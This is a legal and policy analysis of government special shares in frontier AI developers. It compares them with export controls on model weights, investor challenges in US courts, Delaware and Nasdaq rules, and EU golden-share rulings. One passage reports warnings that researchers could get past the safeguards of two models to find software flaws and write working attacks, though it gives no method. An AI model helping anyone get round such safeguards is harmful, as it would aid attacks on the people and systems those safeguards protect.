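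Employees must remain free to resign. Thinking Machines, an AI developer founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta in 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. It still grew from about 30 employees to roughly 120 in a year, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). If a company neither helps with departures nor gets paid for them, it has made no decision for the state to veto. Requiring consent for each resignation would tie researchers to their employer and make it harder for them to push for better pay or safer practices. It would also conflict with California law, which bans most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

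This leaves a gap, because a rival could recruit 50 researchers one at a time without asking the developer for a licence. If they took code with them, the developer would have every reason to sue, whereas Inflection had been paid not to. The government could also prosecute the theft of trade secrets. Neither a lawsuit nor a prosecution would stop the researchers from using the general skills they had learned.

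Ordinary loans need an exemption too. Lenders often restrict a borrower's acquisitions, so the draft rule on vetoes would apply to many routine loans. The charter could exempt standard lender protections until the lender tried to take over the weights or choose directors. Without an exemption, a 21-day wait would have used up half of Poolside's six weeks. Uncertainty would also make borrowing more expensive. An extra half a percentage point of interest on a $10 billion loan would cost the developer $50 million a year.

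Broad wording would damage cloud contracts even more. Every frontier developer depends heavily on a few computing suppliers, so if dependence alone counted as control, each large contract would need the state's approval. A cloud company that hosts a model also has a copy of the weights on its machines. The charter should therefore exempt hosting at approved domestic sites if the contract bars the supplier from using the weights for itself and the developer controls access to them. Customers who only send questions to a model receive no copy. A business that adapts a model to its own documents should also be exempt, as long as the weights stay on computers the developer controls.

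These exemptions would help the holder as well as the company, because an office that had to read hundreds of loan agreements and cloud renewals could easily overlook a licence that gave a rival the training code.

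## Export controls on model weights compared with an ownership veto

A special share would make one developer ask the government before copying its weights abroad. An export control can put the same duty on every developer in the country, whether or not they agree, and breaking it can be a crime. The United States wrote such a control in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law in a different way against two of Anthropic's models, and in October China proposed its own controls.

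### How an export control reaches weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lists goods, software and technology that exporters need a licence to send to the destinations specified for each item. Uploading a file to a server abroad can count as sending it. Controls still apply after export, so a German company that received listed weights might need an American licence to pass them on to a company in India.

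The "deemed export" rule also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a developer in San Francisco gave listed weights to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, it would be exporting them to Canada. The rule does not count American green card holders as foreigners.

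### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) contained the first export control on model weights. It required a licence to send the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any other country. The bureau planned to approve most applications for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse most others, because a single leak could make a model permanently available worldwide.

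Several exceptions narrowed the rule:

- A company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies could receive weights without a licence in most of the world, though not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It had to meet security standards.
- The deemed-export rule did not apply to these companies' foreign employees.
- Developers could publish weights freely, and a closed model no better than the best published one needed no licence.
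- Foreigners could go on using American models through the internet.

The first exception would have let an American developer copy its best model to its own data centre in Brazil without asking permission. A special share could cover this kind of transfer. BIS had decided that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and standing permission under a special share would meet the same need.

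The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which a special share in an American company could not do.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The diplomatic objection seems to be mainly about the rule's limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and the administration dropped the control on model weights along with them. The formal repeal came much later. Gayed (2026) reported it in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* on December 2, 2026.

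### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its newest models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The likely reason, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), is that an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

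The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so within hours it turned both models off for all users worldwide.

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that an export needs a licence because the item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The second provision applies to certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered citizens of every country.

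Lawfare considered the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face. It is less clear whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

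Commerce could reply that a rival can question a model many thousands of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review argues that this is probably not enough. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers would not all be exports just because someone could laboriously extract its abilities from them. However, an employee who handles the weights themselves probably does receive controlled technology.

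Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such cases are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts agency decisions made under it from the usual court review. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether it exceeded its powers.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, citing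 BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) adds that Anthropic had agreed to measures against the misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. Fable 5 was available again by July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The episode shows that export law can be fast but blunt, since a rule about foreigners also cut off American hospitals and banks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models became safer in those 18 days or Commerce merely got the promises it wanted.

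A special share that covered only new releases would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had already released both models when the warning came. Its charter would have needed a power of recall, so that the holder could suspend a model whose release it had approved if new evidence showed that the safeguards didn't work. The charter could limit a suspension to a few days unless an independent panel extended it.

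### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems.

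The Chinese ban depends on a model's data and users, whereas the American rule counted the operations used to train it. A small model trained on military records could fall under the Chinese ban but would have been far below the American threshold. Under either rule, the government has to rely on the developer's own training records, at least at first.

Like the American rule of 2025, the draft mostly does not restrict online access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer might need permission to install its model in a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian customer could use the same model on a server in China. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through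 papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision is still a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it came out.

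### Manus and the move to Singapore

China has shown that moving a company's headquarters abroad might not put it beyond the government's reach. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in June 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced on January 8, 2026 that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus*.

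In a one-sentence decision on April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it. The office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment issued the decision under rules in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, considers it probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under those rules. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the government could have used export controls or competition law instead.

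The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project" instead of naming a company. This made it harder to argue that the seller was a Singaporean firm outside China's jurisdiction. China also had some power over the people involved, of a kind that no clause in an American charter could provide. Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving the country during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026).

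If the Chinese government had held a special share in Manus, it could have refused the company's move to Singapore in June 2025, ten months before it blocked the sale. It would not have needed to reverse a deal the parties had already made. However, a special share stays with the company that issued it. If the founders had resigned and started a new company in Singapore, the government's veto would have covered only the old one.

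American export controls would have handled a similar move poorly. Suppose an American developer had wanted to move to Singapore under the 2025 rule. It could have copied its weights to its own data centre there without a licence, because its headquarters were still in the United States. It would have lost this exception when it moved its headquarters, because Singapore was not one of the 18 allies. BIS would normally have refused to let it receive the weights of its next American-trained model, but the current model's weights would already have been in Singapore. A special share could require the holder's consent for both steps, and the holder could insist that the company delete its foreign copies before moving.

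Controls on chips may now discourage relocation more than the 2025 rule on weights would have. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore could lose that exemption for new chips at its data centres there. It could still move, but it might then have trouble training its next model.

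### The two tools on the same events

The table covers the case where a country has a licensing rule for weights like the 2025 rule and a developer's special share lists all six events.

| Event | Export control on weights | Special share | More useful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders move the headquarters abroad | Does not stop the move, but may stop later transfers of weights | Needs consent before the move | Special share |
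| A foreign buyer appears | Does not stop the sale, but the buyer may need a licence to receive weights | Needs consent before the sale | Special share, alongside CFIUS |
| The company copies weights to a data centre abroad | Needs a licence unless an exception applies | Needs consent unless the holder has given standing permission | Export control, because it also covers rivals |
| The company publishes its weights | Exempt | Needs consent before publication | Special share |
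| Someone steals the weights | Makes it a crime to send them abroad | Can make the company follow security advice beforehand | Neither can bring the weights back |
| Foreigners use the model through the internet | Exempt, though the June letter covered it | Needs consent before the company offers access | Special share before release; a letter afterwards |

An export control usually applies to more companies than a special share, which binds only the company that issues it. But the June letter was just as narrow as a special share, since it named one company and two of its models, while OpenAI's models stayed available.

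Speed depends on how the government uses each tool. BIS gave companies four months to prepare for the 2025 rule, and the next administration abandoned it before the deadline. The June letter took effect within hours. Under a standing rule, the developer must wait for a licence before it acts, and Commerce's regulations allow up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application. A special share can set a shorter deadline and let the developer copy weights to approved sites without waiting.

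A special share adds most to export controls when a company wants to publish its model weights. The 2025 rule exempted published weights, even though anyone can download them, including the foreign intelligence services that export controls are supposed to keep them from. BIS thought the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also said no published model was then known to have passed the 10^26 threshold. A law against publication could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A veto the company had accepted might be easier to defend, although using it would still mean the government was stopping a publication.

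### What a share adds once weights are controlled

A government that worries only about weights going abroad should prefer an export control. A special share is better for blocking a headquarters move, a sale of the company or the publication of weights. It can also cover a sale to an American buyer, where the weights never cross a border, and a decision to move training runs abroad before there are any weights to control.

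A special share might also outlast an export rule that a new administration can drop, because the veto stays in the company's charter after an election. The new administration could still consent to everything, so this permanence is useful mainly because a later government could start using the veto again without writing a new rule.

If export controls and a special-share veto both applied, a developer might have to ask the same department twice for permission to export one copy of its weights, and could get different answers. The charter could avoid this by treating an export licence as the special shareholder's consent to that copy. It could also treat an express exemption under an export rule as consent, unless the company was also planning to move its headquarters. The shareholder would then spend its time on events that export law does not cover.

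A special share would do little to protect the company from another letter like the one in June, because a charter cannot limit Commerce's powers under export law. A developer that volunteered a share would therefore want a separate promise that, except in an emergency, officials would follow the charter's process, with its deadlines and written reasons, before using export controls. That promise might be hard to enforce.

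The letter also suggests another way to obtain a share. Anthropic made commitments about its models while Commerce was blocking them, so Commerce could have asked for a veto over later decisions as well. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether officials would seek an arrangement like US Steel's from AI companies. The government could obtain a share quickly this way, but the company could later argue that it had agreed under duress.

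Commerce's handling of export controls is a reason for the charter to require it to consult other departments if it holds the share. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls on Anthropic's models and that no such review was required, S&P Global reported. By contrast, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule. If Commerce were the special shareholder, one official could therefore make the decision alone, or another department could make it.

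## Challenges by investors in American courts

In September 2008 the insurer AIG was about to go bankrupt. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion at 12% interest, on the condition that the government also get 79.9% of the company. AIG's board agreed, but shareholders sued. Their case shows that it can be hard for investors to win even when a court thinks the government broke the law.

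### The AIG case

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sought more than $20 billion for itself and others, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, ruled that the Federal Reserve Act did not authorise the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to acquire AIG's equity. According to *Starr International Co. v. United States*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the court called this an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had taken property without legal authority. The consent of AIG's board was no defence, because a company cannot give officials a power that Congress has withheld.

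The court awarded AIG's shareholders nothing because the company would have gone bankrupt without the government's loan, and they were better off keeping a fifth of it than they would have been in bankruptcy. The government made a profit of $22.7 billion, according to Quimbee's *Starr International Co. v. United States*.

On appeal, the shareholders lost even the finding of illegality. According to Justia's summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that the claims over the stake belonged exclusively to AIG, so it did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully. AIG's board had already declined to sue. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2018.

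Starr also objected to how AIG made room for the government's shares. According to Mintz's *Federal Circuit Rules that Starr International Lacks Standing* (2017), the company merged every 20 existing shares into one. If a company may issue 150 shares and has issued 100, such a merger leaves five issued and 145 available. Starr lost this claim in both courts.

Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* argues that *Starr* lets the government unlawfully strip shareholders of control as long as it doesn't seize their shares. This slightly overstates the problem, because the company can still sue, though directors who have just made a deal with the government seldom want to.

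An investor would face the same obstacle if the Commerce Department, without statutory authority, demanded a special share in return for lifting an export restriction. Unlike Starr, the investor might be able to argue that the harm falls on shareholders as well as the company, because shareholders have their own right to vote on a merger and a veto can defeat that vote. No court seems to have tested this argument.

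A developer would do better to refuse the share and sue immediately. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, their owners sued at once, and the Supreme Court ruled for them within two months in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. The owners did not have to prove how much money they had lost. The government also has a reason to get clear authority before taking a share, because the developer generally has six years to sue for money, and a new board might do so.

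### Whether a compulsory share is a taking

Congress could authorize a special share, but the Fifth Amendment would still require it to pay "just compensation" for any private property it took. It is hard to say what property a special share would take, because investors keep their shares, dividends and votes, and lose only the freedom to make certain decisions without the government's consent.

Investors' best precedent may be *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though a limit on raisin sales would have had much the same effect on growers without automatically entitling them to compensation. By the same reasoning, a law that makes a developer issue a special share could be easier to attack than an ordinary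 statute that forbids the developer's sale without government consent, because the share is property that the government acquires.

The government would reply that the share is worth nothing and that the law only regulates the company. Courts judge most regulations by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it, and the owners lost because they could still run the station at a profit. Investors in a frontier developer would probably lose too if the veto covered only a few rare decisions. They already know that the government can block foreign takeovers and control exports.

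The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States went much further than a veto. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the company's takings claim because a sale was still possible. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025 against a free-speech challenge.

If a special share did count as a taking, the government would owe what the owners lost, not what it gained. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), a state took the interest on small deposits held by lawyers. It owed the deposits' owners nothing because they could not have earned any interest after costs. With a special share, the government might owe the company's owners billions even though it received no money.

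Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its shares fall 3% on the day the law passes while other technology shares fall 1%. The two-point difference suggests a loss of $20 billion. The true loss would be larger if the law also pulled down the other shares, as it may have, since many technology companies own parts of AI developers or sell them chips. If the government later used its special share to veto a $1.4 trillion takeover, investors would want the lost $400 billion as well. The government could answer that the first fall in the share price already reflected the risk of a veto, so it would be paying twice for the same loss.

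### Shares demanded in return for a permit or contract

The government might instead make the share a condition of something the developer wants. The strictest rules on such conditions come from disputes over building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a couple replace their beach house only if the public could walk across their beach. The Supreme Court held that a condition must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit would. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that the condition must be roughly proportional to the harm the building would do. It applied both tests to conditions set by legislatures in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024).

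If the government required a veto over a developer's sale as a condition of a data centre permit, the veto would probably fail these tests, because who owns the company doesn't affect how much water the building uses. A rule on guarding the model weights stored there would be more likely to pass. However, the Court has not extended these tests to corporate shares.

A licence to sell AI models would raise a different problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require a pesticide maker to submit trade secrets in return for permission to sell its products, as long as the company knew how the government could use them. But in *Horne* it refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property. It is unclear which case a court would follow for AI models. A contract or a lease of federal land would be safer to offer, since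 no company has a right to either.

Even then, the government cannot use a benefit to control what the recipient says elsewhere. It lost *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) after requiring groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began over a contract in autumn 2025, when the department asked the company to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

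On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

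The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, one covering national security systems and the other a broader procurement law from 2018. Anthropic sued in California over the two orders of February 27 and the designation under the first law. It challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, where Congress requires such cases to be filed.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that the measures went much further and were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. An official had complained in the department's own memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance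 to respond first, and that the designation was arbitrary and did not fit the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She rejected a separate claim that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using Claude.

Four weeks later Anthropic lost the other case by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even if the motive was good. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

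Both rulings can stand, because they concern different laws and the California case also covered the wider boycott. Neither dispute is necessarily over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's temporary order of March was on hold. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found that, as of September 3, the court's docket showed no appeal against her August judgment.

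### A veto used as punishment

Suppose Commerce holds a special share in a developer that bans the use of its models for domestic surveillance. The developer asks to copy its weights to a data centre in Norway. An official refuses and hints that the answer would change if the developer dropped the ban.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help Commerce, because the ban is a term on which the company sells its product. Lin's reasoning would help the developer, because she distinguished between the government as a customer, which has considerable freedom to drop a supplier, and the government using its power to make an example of a critic. Blocking a Norwegian data centre over an unrelated policy looks more like the second. Commerce might argue that it was only acting as a shareholder, but the First Amendment limits the government in that role too. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*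 (1995), the Supreme Court applied it even to Amtrak, a railway whose board the government controlled.

The developer would find it hard to prove that its speech was a substantial reason for the refusal, and Commerce could then try to show that it would have refused anyway. Hegseth's posts made motive much easier for Anthropic to prove than it would be against an official who kept quiet. Written reasons would help, since the developer could compare them with Commerce's decisions on other sites. The charter could go further and list the permitted grounds for refusal, so that a company would not need to prove a bad motive if none of them applied to its request.

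If model weights count as speech, stopping a developer from publishing a model raises a stronger objection, because courts rarely let the government block speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, some judges treated source code as speech because programmers read and write it. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody writes them by hand or can read much in them, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether they are speech.

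A company that agreed to the veto would have a harder time objecting. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. That precedent would not help the government much if Congress had imposed the share. The government would then do well to follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Under that procedure, a court might uphold a refusal based on a model's ability to design a pathogen, but it would almost certainly reject one based on the model's answers about the President.

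### Creating the share in Delaware

If a developer agrees to a special share, the main legal risks come from its own shareholders. Creating the share requires a charter amendment unless the charter already lets the board create preferred stock. The board must propose the amendment, and shareholders holding a majority of all votes must approve it. If a company has 1,000 votes and shareholders cast 450 in favour and 150 against, the amendment fails because it needs 501.

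A class of shareholders gets a separate vote on a charter amendment if it would harm rights specific to that class. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, Delaware's supreme court read this protection narrowly. A government veto over mergers would weaken every shareholder's vote in the same way, so holders of ordinary public shares probably could not block the amendment by themselves. At Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the general votes, opposition from public shareholders might therefore not stop it.

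Investors could still sue the directors. Delaware judges usually defer to directors who inform themselves and have no personal interest in a decision, but they look more closely at measures that protect a company from takeovers. Under *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the board must reasonably see a threat and respond in proportion to it. A veto over sales to hostile foreign buyers would be fairly easy to defend, but one covering every sale would be harder, especially if it also kept the directors in their jobs.

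OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh public safety against the share price. Shareholders can challenge how the directors balance the two, but in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which many funds could easily afford.

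A company can grant a veto by contract without a shareholder vote. Moelis, the investment bank whose case prompted Delaware to change its law, promised in 2014 to get its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decision. The trial judge thought this left the board with too little to decide. The supreme court reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late, so the court did not decide how much of its power a board may give away.

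The 2024 statute largely settles that question, but it covers only contracts with current or prospective shareholders, so the Treasury might first have to buy, or plan to buy, an ordinary share. The company must also receive something in return. Directors remain liable if they breach their duties by signing, for example by giving away a veto to win a contract that mainly benefits the chief executive.

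### Nasdaq's voting rule

A developer listed on Nasdaq must also follow Rule 5640, which bars companies from "disparately" reducing or restricting the votes of their existing public shareholders. Its examples include caps on voting and new stock with extra votes per share.

It is unclear how Nasdaq would treat a bare veto. The special share would leave every shareholder with the same number of votes as before, but the government could use it to block a merger they had approved. US Steel is no guide, because Nippon Steel owns all of the company's ordinary shares and they no longer trade. A listed developer could ask Nasdaq for a ruling before its shareholders vote.

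A charter clause cancelling a buyer's votes above 25% is riskier because it closely resembles the caps the rule forbids. The developer would need to adopt it before listing. Anthropic's status as a controlled company would not exempt it from this rule. Nasdaq's harshest penalty is to delist the company. Nasdaq cannot cancel the state's share, but few boards would risk losing access to the stock market.

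### Before listing, after listing or by statute

| | Before listing | After listing | Imposed by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The board and usually the existing shareholders | The board and usually the shareholders, including the public | Congress |
| Claims against directors | Breach of duty | Breach of duty; misleading information before a vote | Few, since they had no choice |
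| Claims against the government | Illegal exaction, if it demanded the share without authority | The same | A taking; a breach of free speech; punishment without trial |
| Stock-exchange problem | Little, if the share exists before trading starts | Rule 5640 | Congress can override the rule |

A share granted before listing is the safest. New investors read about the veto in the prospectus and pay less if they dislike it, so their main claim would be that the company described the veto misleadingly. Anthropic has already listed, so it can no longer do this, but OpenAI still can.

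If a company grants the government a veto after listing, its directors have to justify the decision to shareholders who bought their shares before the veto existed. They would need to show what the company got in exchange, and a vague promise of goodwill from the federal government would not be enough.

A statute removes most of the company-law problems but raises constitutional ones. Congress should define the companies by computing power or spending instead of naming them, because the Constitution forbids laws that punish a particular person without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected this objection to the TikTok law, even though the law named its target, because it saw the law as a security measure and not a punishment. A law that named Anthropic after officials had spent a year insulting the company would be more vulnerable.

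The company can challenge each refusal as a new decision, however the government obtained the share. Even if the share itself is lawful, that would not protect an official who used it for political retaliation.

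## Golden shares before the EU Court of Justice

The AIG shareholders lost on appeal because their main claim belonged to the company. Investors in the European Union have a simpler argument, because the EU treaties forbid member states from restricting the movement of capital. The European Court of Justice has applied this rule to special shares since 2000. Its judgments don't bind the United States or, since Brexit, Britain, but they are an unusually detailed guide to which vetoes a state may keep.

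### The legal test

Buying shares in a company counts as moving capital. A government restricts that movement if its rules make investors from other member states less willing to buy, even if the rules treat everyone alike. Suppose a German fund would pay €100 a share for a Dutch AI developer, but only €95 if a Dutch minister could block a later sale. The veto would be a restriction even though Dutch funds would face it too.

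The state can defend a restriction by showing that it serves public security or another important public interest. If the state relies on public security, there must be "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning that it helps achieve its aim and goes no further than necessary. Purely economic aims don't count, so a government could not defend a veto as a way to protect jobs or keep a national champion.

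The ban also covers capital from outside the EU. But a buyer who wants control may have to rely instead on freedom of establishment, which protects only EU citizens and companies. An American buyer might therefore need the protection of an investment treaty.

### Why Belgium's shares survived

Belgium kept special shares in two privatised energy companies, the pipeline owner SNTC and the gas company Distrigaz. SNTC had to notify the energy minister before selling its main pipelines, pledging them to a lender or changing their use. The minister then had 21 days to object.

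Two government representatives also sat on each board without a vote. Within four working days of a board meeting, they could ask the minister to annul a decision that conflicted with national energy policy. The request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days. A company that had invited the representatives to the meeting would therefore know the outcome within 12 working days.

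The European Commission, which enforces EU law, challenged both shares. The European Court of Justice upheld them in *Commission v Belgium* (2002), relying on these features:

- The companies did not need prior approval, so the minister had to take the initiative to oppose a decision.
- The minister had to act within strict deadlines.
- The powers covered only strategic assets, such as pipelines, and particular management decisions about them.
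- The minister could intervene only if a decision threatened the aims of energy policy.
- The minister had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

The Court based the last point on the Belgian government's statements, which the Commission did not dispute. A state drafting a new share should include the duty to give reasons and the right to go to court in the share's terms.

The Commission had suggested alternatives, such as long-term supply contracts, licences and precise standards for gas companies. The Court doubted that contracts or licences would let the government react quickly enough, and thought that precise standards might restrict the companies more than the veto did. A government could make the same argument for an AI share, since a right to object to a few transfers of model weights may burden a developer less than detailed rules on storing them.

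### Where France and Spain went wrong

France lost its case on the same day, June 4, 2002. Its special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine required the economy minister's approval before anyone could hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes. The minister could also oppose the sale or pledging of majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including those in Gabon and Congo.

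The French government argued that in a crisis it would need to requisition Elf's oil reserves abroad, and that it could do so only if the company's decision-makers stayed in France. A state could make a similar argument about an AI developer with data centres abroad. The Court accepted that securing fuel supplies was a legitimate aim. But according to the judgment, published on BAILII, the decree was defective because its only condition was a general reference to protecting the "national interest", so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse approval.

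The power over the subsidiaries failed for the same reason, even though it was a right to oppose and not a requirement for approval. A state therefore can't make a vague veto lawful just by turning it into a right to object.

The Belgian decrees were not much more precise, since they referred to "the national interest in the energy sector". They seem to have survived because of their narrow list of assets, deadlines and court review as well as their wording, so copying the phrase without those other features would be risky.

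Spain's law required prior approval for mergers, winding-up and other major decisions at five groups of companies. In *Commission v Spain and Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Justice accepted that public security could justify restrictions at the oil, electricity and telephone companies, but not at a tobacco company or a commercial bank. The law was unlawful even for the first three, because it gave officials very broad discretion and gave judges no precise criteria for reviewing how they used it. The law's ten-year limit did not change the result, so an expiry date won't make an excessive veto lawful.

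### Britain's private-law defence

The British government held a special share in BAA, which owned several of the country's international airports. BAA needed the government's consent to wind up or dispose of an airport, and the company's articles stopped anyone from acquiring more than 15% of the voting shares.

Britain argued that the BAA share's terms were ordinary terms of private company law and did not affect investors' access to the market. It deliberately offered no public-interest justification. The Court rejected the argument and, with no justification to consider, held that the share was an unjustified restriction. It never decided whether a narrower veto over airports could have been lawful.

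The private-law argument failed because the state had used its public powers to create the restrictions. The Airports Act 1986 let a minister approve or modify the articles of the company that took over the airports, as the Commission's statement in *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal* explains. An ordinary shareholder has no such power. The European Commission (2004) closed its case against Britain in October 2004, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

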